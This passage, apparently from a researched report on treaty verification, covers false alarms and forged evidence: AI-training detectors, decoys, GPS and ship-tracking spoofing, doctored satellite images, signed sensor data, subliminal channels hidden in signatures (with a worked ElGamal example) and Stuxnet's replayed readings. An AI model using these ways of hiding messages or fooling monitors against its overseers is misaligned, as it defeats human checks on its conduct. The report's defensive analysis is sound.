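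Nuclear reactors release xenon too, but the most troublesome sources are the few plants that make molybdenum-99 for medical scans. They irradiate uranium for a short time and then dissolve it, which releases the xenon soon after it forms. The resulting mix of xenon isotopes can look more like a bomb's than a power reactor's emissions do. Researchers have proposed a limit of five billion becquerels a day for each plant, and some producers have pledged to work towards it, but a large plant can release more than a thousand times that amount.

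This background weakens an otherwise excellent second check. If a station downwind of a plant detected xenon on a third of ordinary days, a detection after a suspicious tremor could at most triple the odds of a test. A second station under the same plume would add almost no further evidence. Analysts can recover some of the lost value by comparing xenon isotopes, tracing the wind backwards and subtracting the releases that plants report. An enforcer would need the same information, including honest emissions data from companies outside the dispute.

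### Nuclear material accounting

To audit a nuclear plant, the IAEA takes the amount of nuclear material present at the start of a period, adds what came in, subtracts what went out and compares the result with what is there at the end. The difference is called *material unaccounted for*. It is rarely zero, even when nobody has diverted any material, because scales and chemical analyses are imprecise and some material sticks to pipes or leaves in waste.

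Inspectors therefore compare the difference with its *standard error*, which is how far measurement error alone would typically move it from zero. The IAEA usually sets the false alarm probability at 5% or less. Its sampling plans aim for a 90% probability of detecting a significant loss where it wants high assurance, and for lower probabilities, such as 50% or 20%, where less is at stake.

These targets conflict at a large plant. A reprocessing plant, which separates plutonium from spent fuel, might handle 8,000 kg of plutonium a year. The IAEA's benchmark for the standard error at such plants is 1%, or 80 kg here. If the errors follow a bell curve, a 5% false alarm probability means raising an alarm only when more than 132 kg appears to be missing. The actual loss would have to reach about 234 kg for the alarm to have a 90% chance of detecting it.

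The IAEA treats 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough for one bomb. If someone diverted 8 kg over the year, the probability of an alarm would rise only from 5% to about 6%. The likelihood ratio is about 1.2, so an alarm would be almost no evidence of a diversion that size. Inspectors therefore also rely on cameras, seals and more frequent inventories. Frequent inventories reduce the material at risk in each period, but twelve independent monthly tests, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would give a plant with no diversion a 46% chance of at least one false alarm a year.

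Real discrepancies have had innocent explanations. In 2003 Japan disclosed that its Tokai reprocessing plant had recovered about 206 kg less plutonium over 25 years than expected. Later that year it revised the gap to 59 kg, after finding that more plutonium had gone into waste and that some earlier estimates were too high. At Britain's Thorp plant in 2005, an accounting discrepancy helped reveal that a broken pipe had leaked dissolved fuel containing about 160 kg of plutonium into a sealed cell. The plutonium had left the process, but it had not been stolen.

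A common IAEA response to ambiguous results is to take the plant's physical inventory again, which is slow and costly (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, 2025). An automatic penalty would take effect before that recount.

### Monitoring AI training runs

A treaty on AI might ban large training runs, which create or improve models, but allow people to use existing models. An enforcer would have to tell whether a chip is training a model or running one, ideally without seeing the operator's code. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, judged this "likely difficult" using outside measurements such as power draw, mainly because a state would try to defeat them. They thought it would be more feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code and could label examples correctly.

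Experiments have since measured error rates. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo (2026) distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, using five-second recordings of a single chip's power draw. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) used the chips' own readings of power, temperature and activity. Their classifier caught 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work.

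In the reported tests, 97.4% of the classifier's training verdicts were correct. That figure would not carry over to a treaty, because 867 of the 1,404 test runs were training. If one in 1,000 monitored periods contained forbidden training, about 3% of the same classifier's training verdicts would be correct. If the enforcer judged a chip every 30 seconds, a chip doing permitted work around the clock would produce about 88 false alerts a day.

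Classifiers may make fewer errors on routine work. Rahman and Tajdari report perfect accuracy on new, undisguised jobs when the classifier had already trained on data from the same types of chip. They also expect a regulator looking for secret training to adjust the classifier's threshold so that it misses less, at the expense of more false positives. An automated enforcer would have reason to set the threshold for fewer false positives, even if it then missed more secret training.

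Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, tested a detector that learns what the operator's declared work looks like and flags anything else. On one chip running one small model, it wrongly flagged 0.6% of five-second periods when the model was generating text and 0.1% when the chip was idle.

To reduce false alarms, Kimpson required three flags in five successive overlapping periods before raising an alarm. This produced one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, 10,000 chips would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day, though a single alarm is a very weak basis for an estimate. No alarm occurred during text generation, but the test included less than half an hour of it, which is too short to rule out a true rate of six an hour.

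Ordinary work can set off these detectors in several ways:

- **Reading prompts.** Before a model answers, it processes the user's text, which loads the chip differently from writing the reply. A published classifier that its developers had hardened against disguised training flagged *all* of this work as training in Kimpson's test. The version without the hardening flagged 2.4%.
- **Incomplete declarations.** When Kimpson's detector had learned only what text generation looked like, it was in alarm for 99.97% of the time that the chip sat idle.
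- **Changes from day to day.** A detector that had learned from about four minutes of text generation flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.
- **Other computing.** Kimpson's detector was in alarm almost constantly during undeclared work that had nothing to do with AI. It was right that the work was undeclared, but an enforcer could not infer that anyone had trained a model.

The problem with reading prompts is an example of shared error. Every chip that serves a chatbot reads prompts, so thousands of chips could raise the same false alarm, and their agreement would not be evidence of a violation. Requiring several flags in a row would not help either, because reading prompts would trigger each one.

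Monitoring a whole data centre might average out some of these errors, but it would also mix the signals of many jobs. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) tests a detector for this purpose on simulated power data, for lack of real data. A simulation can only include the innocent variations that its designers thought of.

Another proposal, *compute accounting*, checks whether an operator's declared jobs explain all the time its chips were running. Baker and colleagues explain that an honest operator could fail this check because the inspector, to prevent cheating, assumes that the chips worked efficiently. If the inspector assumes that they achieved 50% of their theoretical speed, but the operator's software achieved only 40%, the declared jobs would account for only 80% of the chip time, as if 2,000 of 10,000 chips had been secretly doing something else. Baker and colleagues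 suggest using realistic estimates of efficiency and helping operators to reach them.

They also propose six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, devices that intercept data between chips, physical sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. The three technical layers could fail in different ways, but all would compare the chips' activity with the operator's declaration. If a clerk left a computing job out of the declaration, all three could report the same discrepancy. Staff interviews might be a better second check than another technical layer, because an engineer could explain the missing job.

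Neither Kimpson nor Baker and colleagues would punish a state on an alarm alone. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly in nuclear safeguards, which leads to an investigation. Baker and colleagues would first ask the operator for clarification, then investigate more closely if doubt remained. For technology that can enforce a rule as well as verify it, they suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

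## Decoys, false positions and faked satellite images

Developers of AI-training detectors have tested them against operators who disguise forbidden training as ordinary work, but have paid much less attention to attempts to make ordinary work look forbidden.

Arms control has the same imbalance. Its experts have spent decades studying how violations can be hidden, such as by muffling a bomb test in a cavern. They have studied faked evidence of violations much less, probably because faking it seldom looked worthwhile. A cheat benefits as soon as monitors miss the weapon, but someone who fakes a violation benefits only if governments believe the evidence and then agree to act on it. An automatic penalty would remove the need for that agreement.

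There is also less evidence to study when a weapon is fabricated, because there is no real weapon that could turn up years later and expose the deception. The known fabrications are mostly ones that somebody caught, so researchers cannot use them to tell how often such frauds succeed.

### Decoys

A satellite camera records an object's shape and shadow, an infrared sensor records its heat, and a radar records how strongly it reflects radio waves. A decoy produces some or all of the signals that a real weapon would.

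During NATO's 1999 air campaign over Kosovo, Yugoslav forces built decoy tanks from wood and plastic sheeting, and decoy guns from logs on old truck wheels. The Pentagon first said the bombing had destroyed about 120 tanks. NATO later reduced the figure to 93, and *Newsweek* reported in 2000 that an unpublished US Air Force ground survey had found only 14. Decoys explain only part of the gap, since pilots sometimes hit the same wreck twice and Yugoslav forces could tow damaged tanks away.

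Both sides have used dummy weapons in Ukraine. The *Washington Post* reported in August 2022 that wooden copies of the American HIMARS rocket launcher had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles. The Ukrainian steel company Metinvest has made dummy howitzers for less than $1,000 each. The Czech firm Inflatech has quoted prices of $10,000 to $100,000 for inflatable weapons that also imitate heat and radar reflections, while a real launcher costs millions.

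These decoys were meant to attract fire, but on the wrong side of a treaty line they would be counted as violations. The Minsk ceasefire agreements, for example, required both sides in eastern Ukraine to pull heavy weapons back behind agreed lines, and international observers used patrols and drones to count those that remained. One inflatable launcher in such a zone would look like a breach. If a treaty instead limits the number of weapons, dummies matter only when a state is near the limit. A state allowed 50 launchers that owns 48 would appear to break the treaty if the enforcer counted three dummies as real.

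The state might have placed the dummies itself to protect its real launchers from another enemy, and misled the enforcer by accident. Someone who wanted to frame the state would have to get the dummies onto its territory, which is easier in a contested border strip than deep inside the country.

Analysts can often identify a decoy by the lack of activity around it. There may be no tyre tracks, fuel trucks or crew, and its heat signature may never change. An inspector on site can recognise a decoy within a minute, but whoever placed an inflatable launcher can remove it before the inspector arrives. The accused state would then have to explain the disappearance of what had looked like a real launcher.

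Known totals provide another check. An American diplomat told the *Post* that Russia had claimed to hit more HIMARS launchers than the United States had sent. An enforcer with reliable production and delivery records could likewise notice when a count is higher than those records allow.

### False GPS positions

A GPS receiver calculates its position from the arrival times of weak radio signals from several satellites. Jamming blocks those signals with noise, and flight crews usually notice at once because the receiver stops working. Spoofing replaces the signals with counterfeits, so the receiver shows a false position, sometimes without any warning in the cockpit.

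Many ships receive only the original civilian GPS signal. That signal is simple to jam or spoof with freely available tools, according to the UT Radionavigation Laboratory's *Hundreds of Ships in Middle East Struggle Against GNSS Interference* (2026).

IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, says that reports of GPS spoofing rose by 193% between 2023 and 2025, and reports of jamming by 67%. Some of the increase may come from crews getting better at recognising spoofing. Data recorded automatically on aircraft avoid that problem, although they count every loss of the GPS signal, whatever the cause. IATA's *Global Navigation Satellite System GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) gives 28.1 such losses per 1,000 flights in 2021, 39.9 in 2023 and a provisional 57.1 in 2025, a rise of 43% since 2023. IATA names armed forces as the largest source of deliberate,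 disabling interference.

At sea, interference surged when war with Iran began on 28 February 2026. The shipping newspaper Lloyd's List counted 3,719 incidents affecting 2,694 vessels in the first eight days. On one day in March the count passed 600, according to figures reported by gCaptain from the Joint Maritime Information Center (JMIC), which advises merchant ships. By early April JMIC (2026) described the interference as sporadic and localised. These counts combine jamming and spoofing. *Electronic Fog of War* (Schuler, 2026) describes false positions that showed ships off the United Arab Emirates sailing in straight lines towards the Strait of Hormuz.

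If an agreement had barred those ships from the strait, an enforcer relying on reported positions could have wrongly concluded that many of them had violated it. A spoofer can mislead every receiver within range, so fifty ships reporting the same movement may be no better evidence than one ship reporting it.

Crews can detect spoofing by checking GPS against radio beacons, inertial sensors that track the craft's own motion, or information from an air traffic controller. An outsider who has only the reported positions must look for implausible movements, such as dozens of ships travelling in parallel straight lines, and a careful deceiver would avoid these.

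### The false warship tracks of 2020 and 2021

To prevent collisions, ships broadcast their identity, position and course by radio through the automatic identification system (AIS). If someone spoofs a ship's GPS receiver, the crew will unknowingly broadcast the wrong position. Someone can also fabricate broadcasts from a ship that is not transmitting at all.

In Global Fishing Watch's *Systematic Data Analysis Reveals False Vessel Tracks*, data analyst Bjorn Bergman describes how he uncovered the largest known case of false ship positions. His first clue was groups of sailing boats that appeared hundreds of miles out in the Atlantic, although the data supposedly came from antennas on shore with a range of about 60 miles. The boats were competitors in simulated races, and somebody had fed their invented positions into a public website that pools AIS data. Other data providers then passed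 the positions on.

The false warship positions became known when the Swedish newspaper *Dagens Nyheter* reported that nine Swedish navy vessels had appeared on AIS as if on manoeuvres on 4 and 5 February 2021. The navy confirmed that the positions were false. At first Bergman could not tell them from real broadcasts. But AIS messages carry more than a position and a name, and in the other data he found a pattern specific to the false tracks. He then searched a global database for the pattern and found it in the tracks of nearly 100 naval vessels, mostly American and European, between August 2020 and July 2021.

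To test the result, Bergman compared the tracks with pictures from two European satellites. Sentinel-1 uses radar, which works through cloud, reliably detects ships longer than 50 metres and covers any place in Europe about every other day. Sentinel-2 takes ordinary photographs, in more detail but less often. A satellite had passed over at the right time for 15 vessels from seven countries, and in every case the pictures showed empty sea at the position given by the suspect track. Bergman also checked the same vessels at times when their broadcasts looked normal, and each time found the ship at the position it had broadcast.

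One of the 15 was the *Bruce C. Heezen*, a 100-metre American survey ship that AIS placed in the North Sea on 18 September 2020. The radar image showed two fishing trawlers nearby, 35 and 27 metres long, but no survey ship. Its false track entered the Baltic on 23 September, and four days later a normal broadcast placed it off Virginia, too far away to reach in that time. Another set of tracks showed the British aircraft carrier *Queen Elizabeth* off Ireland with five other large warships. A satellite photograph showed none of the six. News reports and other photographs put them in port elsewhere.

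Some of the tracks showed acts that could have started a confrontation. Eleven warships from NATO and allied countries appeared to enter Russian waters near Kaliningrad and Murmansk or the disputed waters around Crimea. One track put the American destroyer *Roosevelt* four nautical miles inside Russia's territorial sea. The supposed visit was so short that no satellite image exists to check it, but Bergman doubted that it happened because a real incursion would have provoked a reaction and made the news.

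The most dangerous case involved the British destroyer *Defender* and the Dutch frigate *Evertsen*. On 18 June 2021, AIS data showed them leaving the Ukrainian port of Odessa and sailing to within two nautical miles of the Russian naval base at Sevastopol, according to The War Zone's *U.S. Destroyer Shows Up Right Off Crimea On Vessel Tracking Sites*. A live webcam showed both ships still moored in Odessa. Five days later, *Defender* did sail through waters off Crimea that Russia claims, and Russia said it had fired warning shots and dropped bombs in the ship's path. An automated enforcer would have punished Britain for a voyage that never happened if it had accepted the first track, and might have dismissed the real transit if it had learned to distrust *Defender*'s tracks.

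Nobody has publicly established who made the tracks. Todd Humphreys, a navigation researcher, said it was easy to make up an AIS signal for *Defender* and thought Russian disinformation was the most likely explanation, according to the UT Radionavigation Laboratory. Anders Puck Nielsen of the Royal Danish Defence College told Euronews (2021) that he suspected the tracks were a message to the ships' crews that Russia was watching them. However, some of the suspect tracks showed Russian warships in Ukrainian and Polish waters. Bergman did not name a culprit and did not know how the false data had entered the system. Supposedly, only antennas on shore had received the false positions, not satellites, and one antenna in Poland had recorded a ship more than 300 miles away.

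The satellite images are strong evidence that the tracks of the 15 vessels were faked. For the other vessels, the evidence is mainly the pattern in the messages, which a forger who had read Bergman's account would try to remove. A forger can also look up when the satellites pass overhead and place the false track between passes. The accused navy could still clear itself by revealing where its ship had been, but it might accept the penalty rather than disclose the position of a warship on a secret mission.

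### The satellite pictures in the MH17 dispute

On 17 July 2014 a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine and killed all 298 people on board. Four days later Russia's defence ministry presented six satellite pictures to suggest that Ukrainian forces were responsible. One, dated the day of the crash, supposedly showed that a Buk missile launcher had left its Ukrainian base. Another supposedly showed two Buk launchers in a field from which they could have hit the aircraft.

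Ukraine's security service said on 30 July that the pictures were fake. Russia rejected the charge two days later and released a sharper copy of the picture with the two launchers. The first detailed public analysis, Bellingcat's *Forensic Analysis of Satellite Images Released by the Russian Ministry of Defense* (2015), came ten months after the briefing. By then, Russian military engineers had used the pictures, among other evidence, to estimate where the missile was launched.

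Bellingcat, which investigates using public sources, found traces of Photoshop in the file of the picture showing the base. The traces proved little, because the ministry had openly added labels. *Error level analysis*, which looks for parts of an image that were compressed differently from the rest, suggested that someone had added a cloud. Bellingcat also compared the vegetation around the base with dated Google Earth pictures and concluded that the ministry had given a false date.

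Critics said that Bellingcat's software was too crude. Two years after the crash, Dill, Lewis and colleagues, who specialize in arms control, repeated the work with Tungstène, a forensic program that police and intelligence agencies use. They also concluded that someone had altered the clouds in one picture, and could think of no reason to add a cloud except to hide features that would reveal the date. In the other picture, the image noise around the two launchers resembled the noise in the added labels more than the noise in the field. Someone might have pasted the launchers in or only sharpened them, but Dill and colleagues considered the picture worthless as evidence either way.

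But the two analyses disagreed about the clouds. Bellingcat thought someone had probably added the cloud on the right, and attributed the odd readings on the left to a harmless change in brightness. Dill and colleagues were almost certain about the left cloud and less sure about the right one. Both teams had only small, heavily compressed copies, so Dill and colleagues asked Russia to release the originals. It would be simpler for an enforcer to accept only original files, preferably ones digitally signed by the satellite.

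In 2022 a Dutch court found that the missile that shot down Flight MH17 had come from a farm field in separatist-controlled territory. The evidence included intercepted telephone calls, photographs of the smoke trail, a protected witness and satellite images, according to The Hague District Court's *Summary of the day in court* (2022). Somebody forging evidence for a different launch site would have had to make all of these sources agree on that site.

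People have often exposed more recent fakes the same way they exposed the MH17 picture, by finding an older image of the same place. After India and Pakistan fought in May 2025, a satellite picture circulated as proof that Pakistan had destroyed an Indian fighter at Adampur air base. Damien Symon, an independent imagery analyst, showed that the picture predated the fighting and that the aircraft was undergoing maintenance. During the Iran war in March 2026, the *Tehran Times* posted a picture of an American radar supposedly destroyed in Qatar. AFP reported that it was an AI-altered Google Earth image of a base in Bahrain, taken the year before.

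### Detecting generated satellite images

The doctored MH17 pictures started from real photographs, but neural networks can also generate fake satellite images. In 2021 Bo Zhao, a geographer at the University of Washington, and his colleagues used one to generate views of Tacoma with the look of Seattle or Beijing. Their fakes became a standard test for detectors. Arndt, Dias and colleagues (2026), in *GDD*, trained five detectors on the 2021 images, and all five correctly classified at least 98% of that collection's test images. On a newer and more varied collection, the same detectors scored between 45% and 64%, where guessing would score 50%.

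High scores elsewhere have the same weakness. Yerzhanuly (2025), in *Deepfake Geography*, reports accuracies of 95% and 87% for two kinds of neural network, but drew the training and test images from the same two collections. The weaker network sometimes mistook genuine deserts and cloudy stretches of ocean for fakes because these scenes have few distinctive features. Secret test sites and ships are often in such places. Many fakes in the older collections are also easy to spot. Arndt, Varshney and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a satellite image manipulation and deepfake localization benchmark dataset*, point to blurring, warped shapes and even website logos. They made 30 better fakes, but had to choose by hand where to put each pasted or generated object so that it looked plausible. Making a convincing fake may therefore mainly require a skilled person's time.

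The newer collection in *GDD* has real images from six sources and fakes from eight generators. The test included some sources and generators that were absent from the training data. The table gives the errors of the five detectors.

| Detector | Fakes missed, familiar generators | Fakes missed, new generators | Genuine images called fake, familiar sources | Genuine images called fake, new sources |
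|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIDE | 1% | 21% | 1% | 18% |
| Co-Spy | 0% | 17% | 10% | 46% |
| DINOv3-sup | 1% | 28% | 1% | 7% |
| SimLBR | 5% | 22% | 7% | 21% |
| UnivFD | 25% | 28% | 45% | 32% |

A detector of faked satellite images can hurt an innocent state by making either of two errors. If it misses a faked picture of a forbidden missile, the enforcer may punish a state that has no such missile. If it calls a genuine picture fake, the enforcer may reject the accused state's best evidence of innocence. This second error may be more likely when the picture comes from a new satellite unlike those in the detector's training data.

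A verdict of "genuine" is also weaker evidence than it sounds. DINOv3-sup passed 99% of genuine images from familiar sources and 28% of fakes from new generators, so the genuine images were about 3.5 times as likely to pass. If an image had a 50% chance of being genuine before the test, passing would raise that to only 78%. If the forger has a copy of the detector and submits only fakes that pass, the verdict provides no evidence that an image is genuine.

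Tests on ordinary photographs are slightly more encouraging. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (2025), many detectors scored below 55% on unfamiliar generators, but the best one reached 93.9% across a wide range of them. This result may not carry over to satellite images.

Someone trying to frame a country for a treaty violation may not need to generate a whole image, because adding one launcher to a real image could be enough. Software for finding such edits marks the pixels it classifies as altered. Arndt and colleagues scored this software from 0 to 1, where 1 means it marked every altered pixel and no others. A program called TruFor scored 0.95 on the image collection it was trained on and 0.27 on theirs. After training on their images, it scored 0.80. Objects copied from elsewhere in the same image were still among the hardest edits for it to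 locate. A forger might use this kind of edit to make one permitted launcher look like two.

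## Authenticating sensor data so that neither side can forge it

Software often misses edits in a finished satellite image, so engineers have also tried to protect records from the moment a sensor makes them. The sensor attaches a code or digital signature to each reading, and if someone later changes the reading, the two no longer match. This is hard to arrange between rival states because the state hosting the sensor and the state receiving its data each suspect the other of cheating.

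Sandia National Laboratories, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, worked on the problem for nearly two decades. Its main example was an unattended seismic station that one superpower would bury on the other's soil to check compliance with a nuclear test ban. Gustavus Simmons, a mathematician at Sandia, described the laboratory's solution in *How to insure that data acquired to verify treaty compliance are trustworthy* (1988). He called the state where the station is buried the *host* and the state that receives the data the *monitor*, and assumed that both would cheat if they could.

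### What each side needs

A guilty host could replace the recording of a bomb test with one of a quiet day, so the monitor needs proof that nobody has altered the data. The host needs to read everything the station sends to check that the station isn't spying. The host also needs protection from a monitor that invents a recording of an explosion and claims the station sent it. If the two disagree, a third party must be able to tell who is right.

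Simmons also required that no state acting alone could weaken the others' confidence in the data. Otherwise a guilty host could leak its own secret key and then argue that anyone might have forged the evidence.

| Method | Can the host alter data unnoticed? | Can the host read the data as they leave? | Can the monitor invent data? | Can a third party settle a dispute? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
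| Encryption with the monitor's key | No | No | Yes | No |
| Open data with a shared-key code | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signature with keys the monitor made | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Signatures by both sides | No | Yes | No | Yes |

### From encryption to joint signatures

To authenticate readings by encryption, the monitor puts a secret key in the sensor and checks each decrypted message for a prearranged pattern. Simmons (1985), in *The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures*, gives the example of a 48-bit reading followed by 16 zeros. A host without the key can only guess at an encrypted message, and one guess in 65,536 would decrypt to a message ending in 16 zeros.

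However, the host cannot read the encrypted messages. *The Use of Public Key Cryptography in Communication System Design* (Adleman and Rivest, 1978) describes a proposed remedy in which the host would record the messages and the monitor would hand over the key at the end of each month. A month was apparently too long to wait, and more frequent handovers made managing the keys too risky.

Alternatively, the sensor can send each reading unencrypted and add a code calculated from the reading and a secret key. The host can then read the data, but the monitor holds the same key as the sensor and can calculate valid codes for readings of an explosion that never happened. If the host gets a copy of the key, it can forge readings too.

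Shared keys are still useful where speed matters. In *Methodology For Monitoring the Correctness Of the Transmission Of Data*, Mukhortova and Afonin compare shared-key codes with signatures for the tablets that inspectors would carry during a test-ban inspection. They recommend shared-key codes for large volumes of routine data and signatures for critical evidence. An automated enforcer would have trouble telling the two kinds of data apart, because a routine reading may become critical evidence a week later.

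A digital signature is made with a private key and checked with a public key, which cannot be used to sign. Adleman and Rivest describe a scheme, taken from an article in *Science* and possibly devised by Simmons, in which the United States would generate both keys, lock the private key inside the seismograph and give the public key to Moscow. Soviet officials could then read every message but could not forge one. However, the United States could keep a copy of the private key and sign a report of an explosion that never happened. The sensor could generate its own key, but the host country would still have to trust whoever built the sensor.

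Simmons's solution was to chain two or more authentication channels, with each party supplying its own. For example, an American unit and a Soviet unit inside the station could both sign every reading, and a record would count only with both signatures. Neither state could forge a record without the other's private key, and each would have to trust only the unit it had built. A neutral organisation could add a third unit. If the host leaked its key, the monitor still couldn't forge a record without the neutral organisation's key, so a third party could continue to trust the data.

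Joint signing lets any signer make the data unusable by breaking its own unit. A guilty host could do this to hide a test. But if the treaty treated missing data as proof of guilt, the monitor could frame an innocent host by switching off its own unit. The treaty would therefore need a way to establish which unit had failed before anyone drew a conclusion from the missing data.

### Messages hidden in signatures

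Signatures also made it possible to spy through a sensor. In 1978 the United States considered a system that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos held them. According to *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998), the Soviet Union would have needed signatures that it could verify and the United States could not forge. Simmons realised that such signatures could carry hidden information, in what he called a *subliminal channel*, and that ten hidden bits are enough to identify one silo in a thousand.

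The history is less certain than the mathematics. ScienceBlogs (2018) reports one reader's doubts about Simmons's account of the arms talks, and adds that he reconstructed some of it from old notes he no longer understood. The US National Security Agency apparently accepted that the method worked in theory but thought it would be easy to prevent.

In the simplest version, the sensor has two secret keys instead of one. A message encrypted with either key decrypts to the same reading, so the host sees only the reading it expects. The monitor encrypts the reading again with each key to see which key the sensor used. The first key means 0 and the second means 1, so each message carries one hidden bit.

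Some signature schemes can hide far more. In the ElGamal scheme, everyone knows a prime number *p* and a base *w*. The signer has a secret number *u* and publishes *k* = *w*^*u* mod *p*, where "mod *p*" means the remainder after division by *p*. To sign a reading *m*, the signer picks a new random number *r* and calculates *x* = *w*^*r* mod *p*. It then finds a number *y* that satisfies:

*m* = *ux* + *ry* (mod *p* − 1)

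The signature is the pair (*x*, *y*). Anyone can check it by confirming that *w*^*m* and *k*^*x* × *x*^*y* leave the same remainder when divided by *p*.

To cheat, the signer replaces the random *r* with a hidden message. Suppose *p* is 23, *w* is 5, the signer's secret number *u* is 7, the reading is 11 and the hidden message is 3. The signature is then (10, 17), which passes the check. A receiver who also knows *u* can put these numbers into the equation and recover the 3. Real systems use much larger numbers, and the hidden message can be as long as the reading. Because recovering the message requires *u*, a monitor that can read hidden messages can also forge readings.

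In *Subliminal-Free Authentication and Signature*, Desmedt (1988) proposed that the host pass on the messages and mix in its own random numbers. In his signature scheme, the sensor first commits to a random number, the host supplies another, and the sensor must sign using the two combined, so it no longer controls the number that would have carried the hidden message. Desmedt also offered a more practical scheme, in which the sensor proves that a message is authentic by answering the monitor's questions. That proof convinces only the monitor, and only at the time, so it would not help a third party judge an accusation later. A sensor could also hide information in the timing of its transmissions, which requires a separate defence.

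### Signatures in the test-ban network

The test-ban network uses public-key signatures. Sandia's *Authentication of data for monitoring a comprehensive test ban treaty* (1996) had recommended them for treaties with many members, where any holder of a shared key could forge data. In *Initial CTBT international monitoring system security findings and recommendations*, Draelos wanted stations to authenticate incoming commands as well, since a false command could change how a sensor works.

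Sandia National Laboratories' *Authentication of Data from the International Monitoring System (IMS)* (2014) describes a system in which a hardware token at the station generates the key pair. The operator sends the public key to a central authority, which issues a certificate linking it to the station. The data centre in Vienna and national data centres check the signature on each block of data. If data fail the check, the Vienna centre does not use them to detect events. The equipment sits in a locked vault, cabinet or building, and a switch reports any intrusion.

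Unlike Simmons's joint signing, this arrangement requires only the station's signature. The host state's own institution usually runs the station, so other governments rely on the token and the intrusion switch to guard against tampering. Analysts also look for sudden changes in a station's background noise and compare its signals with those of other stations, whose coverage often overlaps, as *Putting the CTBT into Practice* points out. To fake an underground test, a forger would have to corrupt several stations and match the times at which real waves would have reached them.

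Signatures also become weaker evidence as they age. The organisation adopted its first signature standard in 1999. Researchers later found flaws in SHA-1, the method it used to condense each message before signing, and the standard's keys became too short. Miljanovic, Marty and colleagues describe a move to a stronger algorithm, ECDSA, in *Improvements to the Standard Station Interface (SSI) software*. Staff tested it in Brazil, Paraguay and Ukraine in 2018. If an old reading were disputed now, its original signature would be weaker proof than when the station made it, unless somebody had since re-signed the archive with a stronger method.

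Miljanovic and colleagues called key management a frequent source of problems when installing the software. In April 2026 the CTBTO was still teaching station operators to generate keys and install certificates themselves, in its *Technical Training for PKI Operators for IMS Radionuclide and Waveform Stations*. An operator's mistake could make valid data fail the signature check, so an enforcer should not treat a failed signature alone as evidence of tampering.

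The test-ban organisation's encrypted links make it very difficult to falsify data, but other seismic networks may have weaker protection. Greek researchers found that they could interrupt and falsify data from networked seismic sensors, according to Route Fifty's *Sensors That Track Earthquakes Are Hackable, Researchers Find* (2021). An enforcer that added data from other networks to improve its coverage would need to check how each one protects its data.

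### Signed photographs and AI chips

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group, publishes a standard for signing images. A camera that follows the standard attaches a signed record of where the picture came from, and editing software can add a signed entry for each change. Surveillance satellites could sign their pictures in the same way. A missing record would be weak evidence of tampering, because many devices do not create these records and software can easily remove them.

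Cameras can also sign pictures they did not take. In September 2025 a photographer, Adam Horshack, showed that Nikon's Z6III would put a mathematically valid signature on an image from elsewhere if he combined it with a new exposure inside the camera. Nikon suspended its image authentication service and revoked the certificates.

AI chips can sign reports about the software they run, a process called *remote attestation*. When a chip starts up, it calculates a digital fingerprint of its software and signs the fingerprint with a key installed at the factory. An inspector compares this fingerprint with that of the approved software. In principle, this could show that a data centre is running only permitted programs, without exposing its data.

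Attestation has the same problem as the seismograph whose keys the United States made, because the manufacturer controls the keys. If an American company made the chips in a Chinese data centre, China would have to trust that company not to sign a false report of forbidden training. Baker and colleagues list untrusted suppliers among the severe security challenges for this approach. They suggest, as one alternative, that both sides vet the devices that intercept data between chips. These devices could also work with existing chips. They expect states to be able to get round both methods until research makes substantial progress.

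The host also has an advantage because it has physical access to the machines. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated TEE.fail, an attack that used less than $1,000 of equipment to extract attestation keys from Intel server processors. With those keys, they could fake attestation reports and bypass protections on Nvidia's AI chips.

### False data inside a trusted system

Simmons assumed that a trustworthy sensor already existed and that the only way to cheat was to tamper with its data. But a genuine camera will sign a picture of an inflatable missile launcher, and a genuine receiver will sign a spoofed position. If the false data incriminates the host, the signature makes things worse, because the host can no longer argue that someone altered the record.

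Stuxnet, the malware that attacked Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, put false readings into a system that the plant's operators trusted. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most experts attribute it to the United States and Israel, which have never officially acknowledged it. Ralph Langner, a German specialist in industrial control systems, found that one version recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor readings and replayed them in a loop, so the operators' screens showed the plant running normally while the malware closed valves and pressure built up in the centrifuges.

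The same method could make a compliant plant appear to break the treaty, by replaying readings from a forbidden process. Whether a signature would expose this depends on where the system adds it. Stuxnet changed the data in the controllers, after the sensors had made their measurements. If each sensor had signed and numbered its own readings, the repeated numbers would have exposed the replay. *CoCIM Data Authentication* (Brotz, 2019) describes a treaty-monitoring device that signs and numbers its readings, and whose case destroys the private key if anyone tampers with the case. But if malware reaches the sensor's own software, the sensor will sign and number false readings as if they were new.

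Engineers can test for replayed sensor readings by making a small random change to a process and checking that the readings respond. This detects a simple recording but may miss malware that adds a false signal to live data.

Attackers can also steal signing keys. Some of the files Stuxnet installed on Windows computers had valid signatures made with keys stolen from two Taiwanese technology companies. A sensor network therefore has to protect its keys, its certificate authority and the software updates it sends to stations.

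An attacker who corrupted a station's software before delivery could insert false readings that the sensors would then sign. AI systems that can find and exploit software flaws may make such attacks more common.

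## Adversarial examples and poisoned training data

A valid signature shows that nobody has altered a satellite picture since the camera took it, but software still has to work out what the picture shows. An attacker can target that software instead of the record. An *adversarial example* is an input altered, often slightly, so that a machine learning model misclassifies it. In *data poisoning*, the attacker corrupts the examples a model learns from so that it later makes the errors the attacker wants.

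### From a picture to a score

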